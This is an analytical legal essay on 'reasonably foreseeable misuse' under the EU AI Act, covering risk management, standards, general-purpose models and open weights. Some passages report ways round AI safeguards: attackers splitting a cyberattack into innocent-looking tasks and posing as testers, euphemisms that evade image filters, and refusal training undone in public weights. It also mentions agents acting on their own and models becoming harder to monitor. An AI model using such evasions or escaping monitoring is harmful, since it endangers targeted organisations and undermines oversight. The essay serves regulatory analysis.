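Article 9(3) limits the whole article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information. A provider of software that ranks emergency calls, for example, does not have to address a shortage of ambulances. Taken literally, the limit would perversely exempt a grave risk from the test of acceptable residual risk if no provider could reasonably reduce it. This should be rare in practice, because a provider can nearly always give deployers some information that reduces a risk, even if only about when not to use the system.

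A second limit concerns retraining, which is often the most direct way to change what an AI system does. Under Recital 65, measures against foreseeable misuse should not require the provider to give the system specific additional training, although the recital encourages providers to consider it. A provider can often comply with both the recital and Article 9 by changing the interface or removing a function. If retraining were the only effective measure, the recital would conflict with the article's duty to reduce risks through design, which a recital cannot override.

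Articles 13 and 14 also address misuse. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe any known or foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that may lead to risks. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks in both intended use and foreseeable misuse. The people overseeing a system must be able to disregard or override its output and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on that output.

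### An example with emergency calls

The figures in this example are invented. A control centre receives 10,000 emergency calls a month, and its software ranks 100 of them too low. Dispatchers are instructed to listen to every call and correct the ranking if necessary. When they do so, they catch 90 of the errors, and the centre misses 10 urgent calls. After a few months, the dispatchers have noticed that the software is nearly always right, and they routinely accept its ranking. They now catch only 50 errors, so the centre misses 50 urgent calls, five times as many as before, although the software is just as accurate.

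The software's accuracy encourages this misuse. A dispatcher who checks 100 rankings will find one error on average, so checking seems like a waste of time. Greater accuracy might even lead to more missed calls. Suppose the provider halves the number of errors to 50, and the dispatchers trust the new version so much that they catch only 10. The centre then misses 40 urgent calls, four times as many as attentive dispatchers missed with the less accurate version.

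The provider should begin with design. It has to work on the 100 wrong rankings anyway, because they occur in intended use and the recital's concession on retraining covers only misuse. To address the misuse, it could hide the ranking until the dispatcher has listened and entered their own judgment. Suppose dispatchers then catch 75 errors, leaving 25 missed calls. As a control, the software could send the low-ranked calls whose rankings are least certain to a second dispatcher. If that dispatcher catches another 10, 15 missed calls remain.

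Information and training come last. The instructions should state how many urgent calls a centre can expect to miss if dispatchers accept the ranking without listening, and how many calls each dispatcher can handle before the test results no longer apply. Training could include recorded calls with deliberately wrong rankings. But a provider that relied on these measures alone would be depending on the attention of dispatchers who had already stopped listening. Human oversight under Article 14 has the same problem, because here the overseer is also the person misusing the system.

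The provider must still decide whether 15 missed calls a month are acceptable. If dispatchers without any software would miss 30, the protected system halves that number, while the misused system does more harm than having no software. If a competitor's system misses only five, 15 looks much worse. Article 9 does not specify which comparison the provider should make.

### What the draft standard adds

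A harmonised standard is supposed to turn these general duties into a procedure that companies can follow. The draft for Article 9 is CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026). It repeats the Act's definition of foreseeable misuse almost word for word and adds two notes, which extend foreseeable behaviour to all types of relevant users and confirm that misuse can be intentional or unintentional. The definition does not include the word "lawful", which CEN and CENELEC used in their earlier guidance.

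The draft changes the meaning of harm much more. It adds "interference with fundamental rights" to the injuries and damage to health in Guide 51's definition. Damage to property or the environment now counts only when it can lead to one of these harms. Reading someone's private data without consent, for example, interferes with their right to privacy even if they suffer no loss.

The draft requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not set any acceptable levels. It defines acceptable risk only by what society accepts, as Guide 51 does for tolerable risk. The provider of the emergency-call software would therefore have to write down and justify a criterion itself, because the draft does not set a maximum number of missed calls.

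This draft may still change. National standards bodies received it for comment in May 2026. In Germany, the public could comment from 11 September to 11 November, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a notice from DIN, the German standards institute. Publication is forecast for 30 March 2027. The draft relies on CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* for logging, transparency and human oversight, which is due two months later. The European Parliament reports that only one standard, on quality management, had been published by October 2026.

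After prEN 18228 is published, the European Commission must review it and cite it in the Official Journal before it has full legal effect. Even then, a provider would be presumed to meet the legal requirements mainly because it followed a sound procedure, since the standard sets no level of safety.

### New dates, and a separate route for machinery

The missing standards are one reason the EU postponed the rules. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III, and a year later to AI in regulated products. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

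Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption extends to new units of the same type and model, so a provider could keep selling an unchanged system for years. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A public control centre that buys call-ranking software in 2026 could therefore use it for nearly four years before Article 9 protects its callers.

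The amendment also removed machinery from the products to which the high-risk requirements apply directly. If a crane uses AI to decide whether a load is safe to lift, its manufacturer will follow the Machinery Regulation instead of Article 9. The European Commission must add requirements to that Regulation that reflect those of the AI Act and give a consistent level of protection. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may use the standards written for the AI Act once they are available.

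It is not yet clear what this means for misuse. The Machinery Regulation still has the older definition, which does not mention interaction with other systems. The Commission could cover such interaction in the new requirements, and probably should, since a crane's AI may well take instructions from other software on the site. For other regulated products, such as lifts, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law gives equivalent protection, so that parts of Articles 9 to 15 need not apply in full.

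### Are rights a matter of probability and severity?

The AI Act defines risk as Guide 51 does, as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Critics object that this definition suits injuries better than violations of rights. One can count injuries and roughly compare them. A system that secretly monitors employees interferes with their privacy every time it runs, so estimating the probability of harm adds nothing. Courts usually ask instead whether the interference has a legal basis and is necessary and proportionate.

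Adding up harms can also hide unfairness. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 emergency callers have a strong foreign accent, and that eight of the 10 calls missed in intended use come from them. Their risk of a missed call is 1.6 per cent, about 76 times that of the other callers. A provider that looks only at the total will see 10 missed calls, just as it would if the errors were spread evenly.

A risk assessment does not have to reduce everything to one number. CEN-CENELEC's draft defines severity with a note that it need not be numerical. The draft also distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, which the law lets others limit on certain conditions. A provider can calculate the risk for each group of callers separately, and it is more likely to discover the problem with accents if it has to look for it before sale. Unlawful discrimination remains unlawful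 even if the risk score is acceptable.

This reply works well for finding and reducing risks to rights, but less well for deciding which risks are acceptable. People can at least argue about a criterion like "fifteen missed calls a month". An acceptable probability of violating an absolute right is much harder to specify. In principle the obvious answer is zero, but no provider of police software could guarantee that.

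### Who decides what is acceptable?

The other main criticism is that the Act leaves too much to providers. They judge which misuse is reasonably foreseeable, which risks they can reasonably reduce and whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and they have a financial interest in all three judgments. For example, the company that sells the emergency-call software would itself decide whether 15 missed calls are acceptable. For most uses in Annex III, no outside body checks these judgments before sale. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, outside assessment of Annex III uses currently concerns only biometric systems, such as facial recognition.

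Defenders of the Act can point out that machinery makers have long assessed most of their own products. No regulator could set a sensible limit in advance for every kind of AI system, and a fixed limit might discourage providers from doing better. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann reads the Act as requiring measures that reflect the state of the art, and proposes criteria for calibrating its main requirements. Under Recital 65, providers should also involve experts and outside stakeholders when relevant, and document and explain their choices in records that authorities can examine later.

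Providers must define their test thresholds in advance, which is a useful constraint. A company that has set a limit of 20 missed calls cannot quietly raise it to 50 after seeing the results, but it can choose 60 at the start. An authority that thinks 60 is too high may have little evidence for a lower limit, because many AI systems still lack the accident record that exists for cranes.

The people who write the standard therefore have considerable influence, even if they set no limits, because they decide what evidence a provider needs and whom it should consult. The callers whose lives depend on the ranking are unlikely to sit on the standards committee. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness in how these standards are developed.

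## Which misuse of a general-purpose model is foreseeable

Article 9 covers only high-risk systems, and a system's intended purpose usually determines whether it is high-risk. This test works for software that ranks emergency calls, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose AI model, which can perform many distinct tasks and which companies can build into many systems. People use ChatGPT, an assistant built on such models, for recipes, contracts and homework.

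### The missing purpose

The main objection to applying the concept of foreseeable misuse to these models has four steps:

1. Under the AI Act, misuse is use that departs from the intended purpose.
2. A general-purpose model has no specific intended purpose.
3. If its purpose is therefore "anything", no use departs from it, and even fraud is not misuse.
4. If it has no purpose at all, every use departs from it, and writing a poem is misuse too.

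Either way, the definition doesn't identify the uses worth worrying about. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, made a version of this objection while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act. They noted that GPT-3, a language model without an intended purpose, came out in June 2020, ten months before the European Commission proposed a law that relied heavily on intended purposes. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose AI only after ChatGPT became popular, and Boine and Rolnick thought those rules fitted badly into a text written around end uses.

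Even a general-purpose model can have an intended purpose under the EU AI Act, because the Act defines that purpose as the use the provider specifies. Article 53 also requires most providers of such models to document their intended tasks and acceptable use policies. If a policy forbids fraud, for example, using the model for fraud is misuse.

This reply preserves the definition, but it gives the provider a lot of control. A company could forbid every use that would impose legal duties on it and still profit from customers who ignore the ban.

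### An employer who ignores the policy

Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for a job, pastes the CVs into an assistant and asks for the best 20. The assistant's usage policy forbids using it for recruitment. Software that sorts job applications is on the Act's high-risk list, and Angene (2026) explains in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that it may be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. In this example, that person may never see the other 380 CVs.

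Article 25 determines who must meet the high-risk duties. A deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk. The employer seems to meet the third condition. DLA Piper (2026) goes further and argues that the user of a tool such as ChatGPT or Copilot defines its intended purpose, because the user decides what to do with it. That is hard to reconcile with the Act, which defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends.

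The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) start from what the provider has told its customers. The Commission published the draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July. Adoption is scheduled for the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), and even the final version will not be binding.

Under paragraph 12 of the draft, if a provider presents a general-purpose system as broadly applicable without consistently limiting it or excluding high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses, particularly where they are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable". Forbidding a use in the terms of service does not help a provider whose examples or marketing promote it. DLA Piper notes that this standard may be hard to meet, because many providers explicitly advertise their products for recruitment and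 other sensitive work.

The employer's duties therefore depend on what the provider publishes about the assistant. If the provider advertises it to HR departments, CV screening is part of its intended purpose despite the policy. The provider then has a high-risk system, and the employer is only its deployer. If everything the provider publishes is consistent with the policy, the assistant is not high-risk, and the employer probably becomes the provider of a high-risk system by using it to screen CVs. Even a small firm would then owe the full set of provider duties, including risk management, testing and technical documentation.

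The employer, as the new provider, would also get little help from the original one. The original provider must normally supply documentation, information about known failures and technical access for testing. But under Article 25 as amended in 2026 (Official Journal of the European Union), it owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A clear ban on using the system for recruitment arguably meets that condition. The employer would then have to assess a system it cannot inspect, so the only realistic way to comply is to stop using the assistant for recruitment.

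Foreseeable misuse has little effect on either outcome. If the provider advertised CV screening, it is an intended use. If the provider genuinely excluded it, it is highly foreseeable misuse, but the assistant is then not high-risk, so Article 9 does not oblige the provider to assess it. Foreseeability matters only earlier, when the Commission uses it to decide what the intended purpose includes. The law firm PLMJ (2026) observes that this blurs the line between intended purpose and foreseeable misuse.

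The software trade association BSA objects to paragraph 12 for a related reason. Its *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach* (2026) argues that no provider can technically rule out every foreseeable high-risk use, and that the draft guidelines therefore replace a test of purpose with a test of capability. BSA wants the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses. Its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) adds that providers may be unable to see or control what customers do, and that usage policies that actively limit high-risk uses should count.

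In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, abeldantas, a member of the Commission's AI Act Advisory Forum, replies that paragraph 12 covers only systems that providers sell as able to do anything, without real limits. He adds that providers can restrict uses, since they already train models to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions.

He is right about the text, which calls for clear and coherent limits and does not require a provider to prevent every forbidden use. His comparison with bombs is less convincing. A request for bomb-making instructions is fairly easy to recognise, but a request to compare two CVs might come from an employer or a student deciding which version of her own CV to send.

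Other groups mainly want clarity about their legal position. AFME, which represents banks and other financial firms, would prefer a system to be treated as unsuitable for high-risk uses unless expressly stated otherwise. The campaign group CDT Europe wants the European Commission to specify when a deployer that changes a system's purpose takes on the provider's responsibilities, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

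### Duties that do not depend on a purpose

The Act's rules for the models themselves avoid much of this difficulty. They have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. Besides the documentation already mentioned, Article 53 requires providers to adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data and give information to companies that build systems on their models.

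Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including by having testers try to make them do harmful things. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add others.

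Neither article uses the phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse". *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act's definition of systemic risk refers instead to "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on matters such as public health, safety and fundamental rights. This wording removes the need to identify an intended purpose, because an epidemic, for example, is a negative effect whatever the provider meant the model to do.

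Foreseeable misuse of a general-purpose model also includes crime. Recital 110 of the AI Act, which covers systemic risk, mentions intentional misuse and the ways a model might make weapons easier to develop. European standards guidance on abuse suggests that providers of ordinary products can ignore unlawful use. If that were true here, Article 55 would lose most of its purpose, because building biological weapons is almost always unlawful.

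The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes how providers can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary. A provider that signs first lists the risks that could stem from its model and works out which of them are systemic. It must always include four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- large-scale cyberattacks
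- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour
- loss of human control over the model

The first three largely concern deliberate misuse. For each systemic risk, the provider then develops scenarios of how the harm might happen and uses them to guide its tests of the model. In one scenario, a biology graduate might ask for help with a dangerous virus, and the provider would measure how much further she gets with the model than with a search engine. The provider doesn't first have to decide whether virology is an intended use of the model.

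Providers can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but only a harmonised standard creates a presumption that they comply. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

Article 55 may also not apply to a model whose misuse is foreseeable. ESM3 designs proteins, and its developer has published the smallest version for anyone to download. Qureshi and colleagues judge that it could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, although other researchers doubt that current biological tools add much to the real risk. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate language. ESM3's training took about ten times that many operations, but it generates proteins, so it probably does not count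 as general-purpose. In that case Article 55 does not apply, because it covers only general-purpose models with systemic risk.

### Is documented misuse foreseeable?

Machinery makers learn what misuse is foreseeable partly from accidents with similar machines, and AI providers now publish comparable reports of how their models are misused. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. The attackers had split the work into innocent-looking tasks and pretended to be a security firm testing defences. After such a report, a company with a similar product would struggle to argue that another attack of this kind was unforeseeable.

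The argument is sound, but such reports are an incomplete guide. They cover only misuse that a provider has noticed, so they probably under-represent careful criminals. They also show that some users will attack computer networks, but not which users will. The same gap between general and particular foreseeability matters in the chatbot lawsuits. And if each published case makes later cases legally foreseeable, a company's lawyers may advise it to publish less.

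Compulsory reporting reduces that last problem. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent safety incidents they had, where these affected the EU and how the companies changed their risk assessments in response. Some of the incidents involved AI agents acting on their own, without anyone misusing them. According to an open letter he summarises, the most demanding duties still rest on what providers declare about themselves, and the EU should develop the capacity to check those declarations.

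For one kind of misuse, the law no longer leaves the conclusion to providers. The ban on "nudification" systems, which make fake nude pictures of real people, and on systems that make child sexual abuse material has applied since 2 December 2026. As the Official Journal of the European Union shows, even a provider that never intended its image generator to make such material breaks the ban if two conditions hold:

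- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can obtain without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" to reliably prevent that outcome, "taking into account reasonably foreseeable misuse", and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

Because lawmakers have named the forbidden result, this test doesn't require anyone to decide what an image generator is for before deciding whether someone has misused it. Under the preamble, providers should also anticipate attempts to get round the safeguards. If a generator blocks an obvious word, the provider should expect users to try euphemisms, and it must take reasonable steps when someone reports one that works.

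It is less certain how effective the safeguards must be. The article requires them to "reliably prevent" the material, but under the preamble they are adequate if they follow the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A filter that stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts might meet the preamble's standard, even though it would let 1,000 images through on a service that receives a million attempts.

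The approach also depends on lawmakers naming each harm, which they tend to do after many people have suffered it.

### When the weights are public

Many safeguards work only while the provider runs the system. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, people can run it on their own computers without the developer's filters, account bans or monitoring. This removes most of the second step of the three-step method and reduces the third to licence terms against criminal use, which criminals can ignore. The developer is then left with the design of the model itself as the main way to prevent misuse.

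One option is to remove dangerous material from the training data. The preamble to the nudification ban lists "data cleaning" among the possible safeguards, and a developer worried about hacking could likewise leave out material on cyberattacks. This would probably weaken the model's hacking skills without eliminating them, because a model that programs well can work out much of hacking without having read about it.

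Removing the material can still be worthwhile. Developers more commonly train a model to refuse harmful requests, but when the weights are public, a user can often undo that training easily, like a machine guard that comes off without tools. Restoring missing knowledge is harder because someone has to teach it to the model again. However, removing the material also makes the model less useful to people who test hospitals' and banks' defences, because they need many of the same skills as attackers.

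If better design can't reduce the risk enough, the developer has to consider whether to publish the weights at all. Recital 110 supports this by listing "release and distribution strategies" and "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that influence systemic risk (quoted in Khutsishvili, 2025, *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*). The developer could delay publication while others fix the security holes that its model can find, publish a weaker model, or offer access only through its own servers.

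The nudification ban is less clear on this point. Under its preamble, the corrective measures a provider must take after release depend on how it distributed the system, with open-source releases as the example. The better reading is that developers who cannot withdraw what they have published must do more before release, because the duty to prevent the prohibited material has no exception for public weights. The preamble could also be read as a concession to those developers.

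### Developer, fine-tuner or deployer

Suppose a developer publishes a model, a second company fine-tunes it (trains it further) for security work, and a third offers the fine-tuned model to customers. One customer uses it to break into a hospital's network. All three companies could have foreseen that somebody might do this.

One argument for placing the duty on the developer is that the developer decides what the model learns, can test it before anyone else has it, and usually has the most money and expertise. A good measure at this stage also protects everyone downstream. An objection is that the developer doesn't know who the customers are or what they want. BSA argues that the company that puts a low-risk system to a high-risk use should be responsible, and that regulators and users are better off with one clearly accountable provider than with several who share responsibility.

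Fine-tuners are the easiest group to overlook. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The threshold therefore exempts thousands of harmless businesses from duties designed for large laboratories, along with anyone who removes a model's safeguards and uploads the result.

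The deployer knows the most about how the model is actually used. It can check who its customers are and notice when one of them starts scanning a hospital's network, but it usually cannot retrain the model. Article 25 is meant to address such gaps in high-risk systems by requiring the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, except those that supply general-purpose models. A developer probably could not sign such an agreement with everyone who downloads its weights.

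BSA's single accountable provider makes good sense for the employer with the CVs, where one party chose the use and could easily have chosen otherwise. It makes much less sense for a cyberattack, where each company can take a measure that the others cannot. Each company should probably have a duty to take the measure available to it. The developer would be responsible for training and release, the fine-tuner for preserving the safeguards, and the deployer for checking customers.

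The same problem arises within a company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers who follow the Code must allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Otherwise, a safety team might foresee a misuse but nobody with the power to delay a release would have to act on it.

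### Capabilities that nobody predicted

Some critics think that foreseeability is the wrong basis for regulating these models. Khutsishvili argues that the Act's definition of risk assumes that people can foresee harms and reasonably estimate their probability. In her view, general-purpose models interact with society in ways that make their harms impossible to predict clearly, so a risk assessment can give regulators false confidence. She would prefer rules whose categories are provisional and change as experience accumulates.

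Nobody has a good estimate of how likely a particular model is to help cause an epidemic. But a provider can foresee a misuse without predicting a capability years ahead, because it can test the finished model before release. A developer can measure whether its new model hacks better than the old one without a theory of how hacking skills emerge. If an ordinary test would have revealed a dangerous skill, a provider that skipped the test has a weak claim that the misuse was unforeseeable. Surprising capabilities are therefore a reason for more testing, which Article 55 already requires for the most capable models.

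Testing has its own limits, because testers look mainly for dangers they have thought of, and users may later combine a model with tools that did not exist during testing. The results may also be getting harder to trust. According to Uuk, the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Some misuse will surprise even a careful provider, at least the first time. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can then change the safeguards for everyone. Publishing the weights gives a provider more reason to test thoroughly before release, because it can improve its next model but not the copies people have already downloaded.
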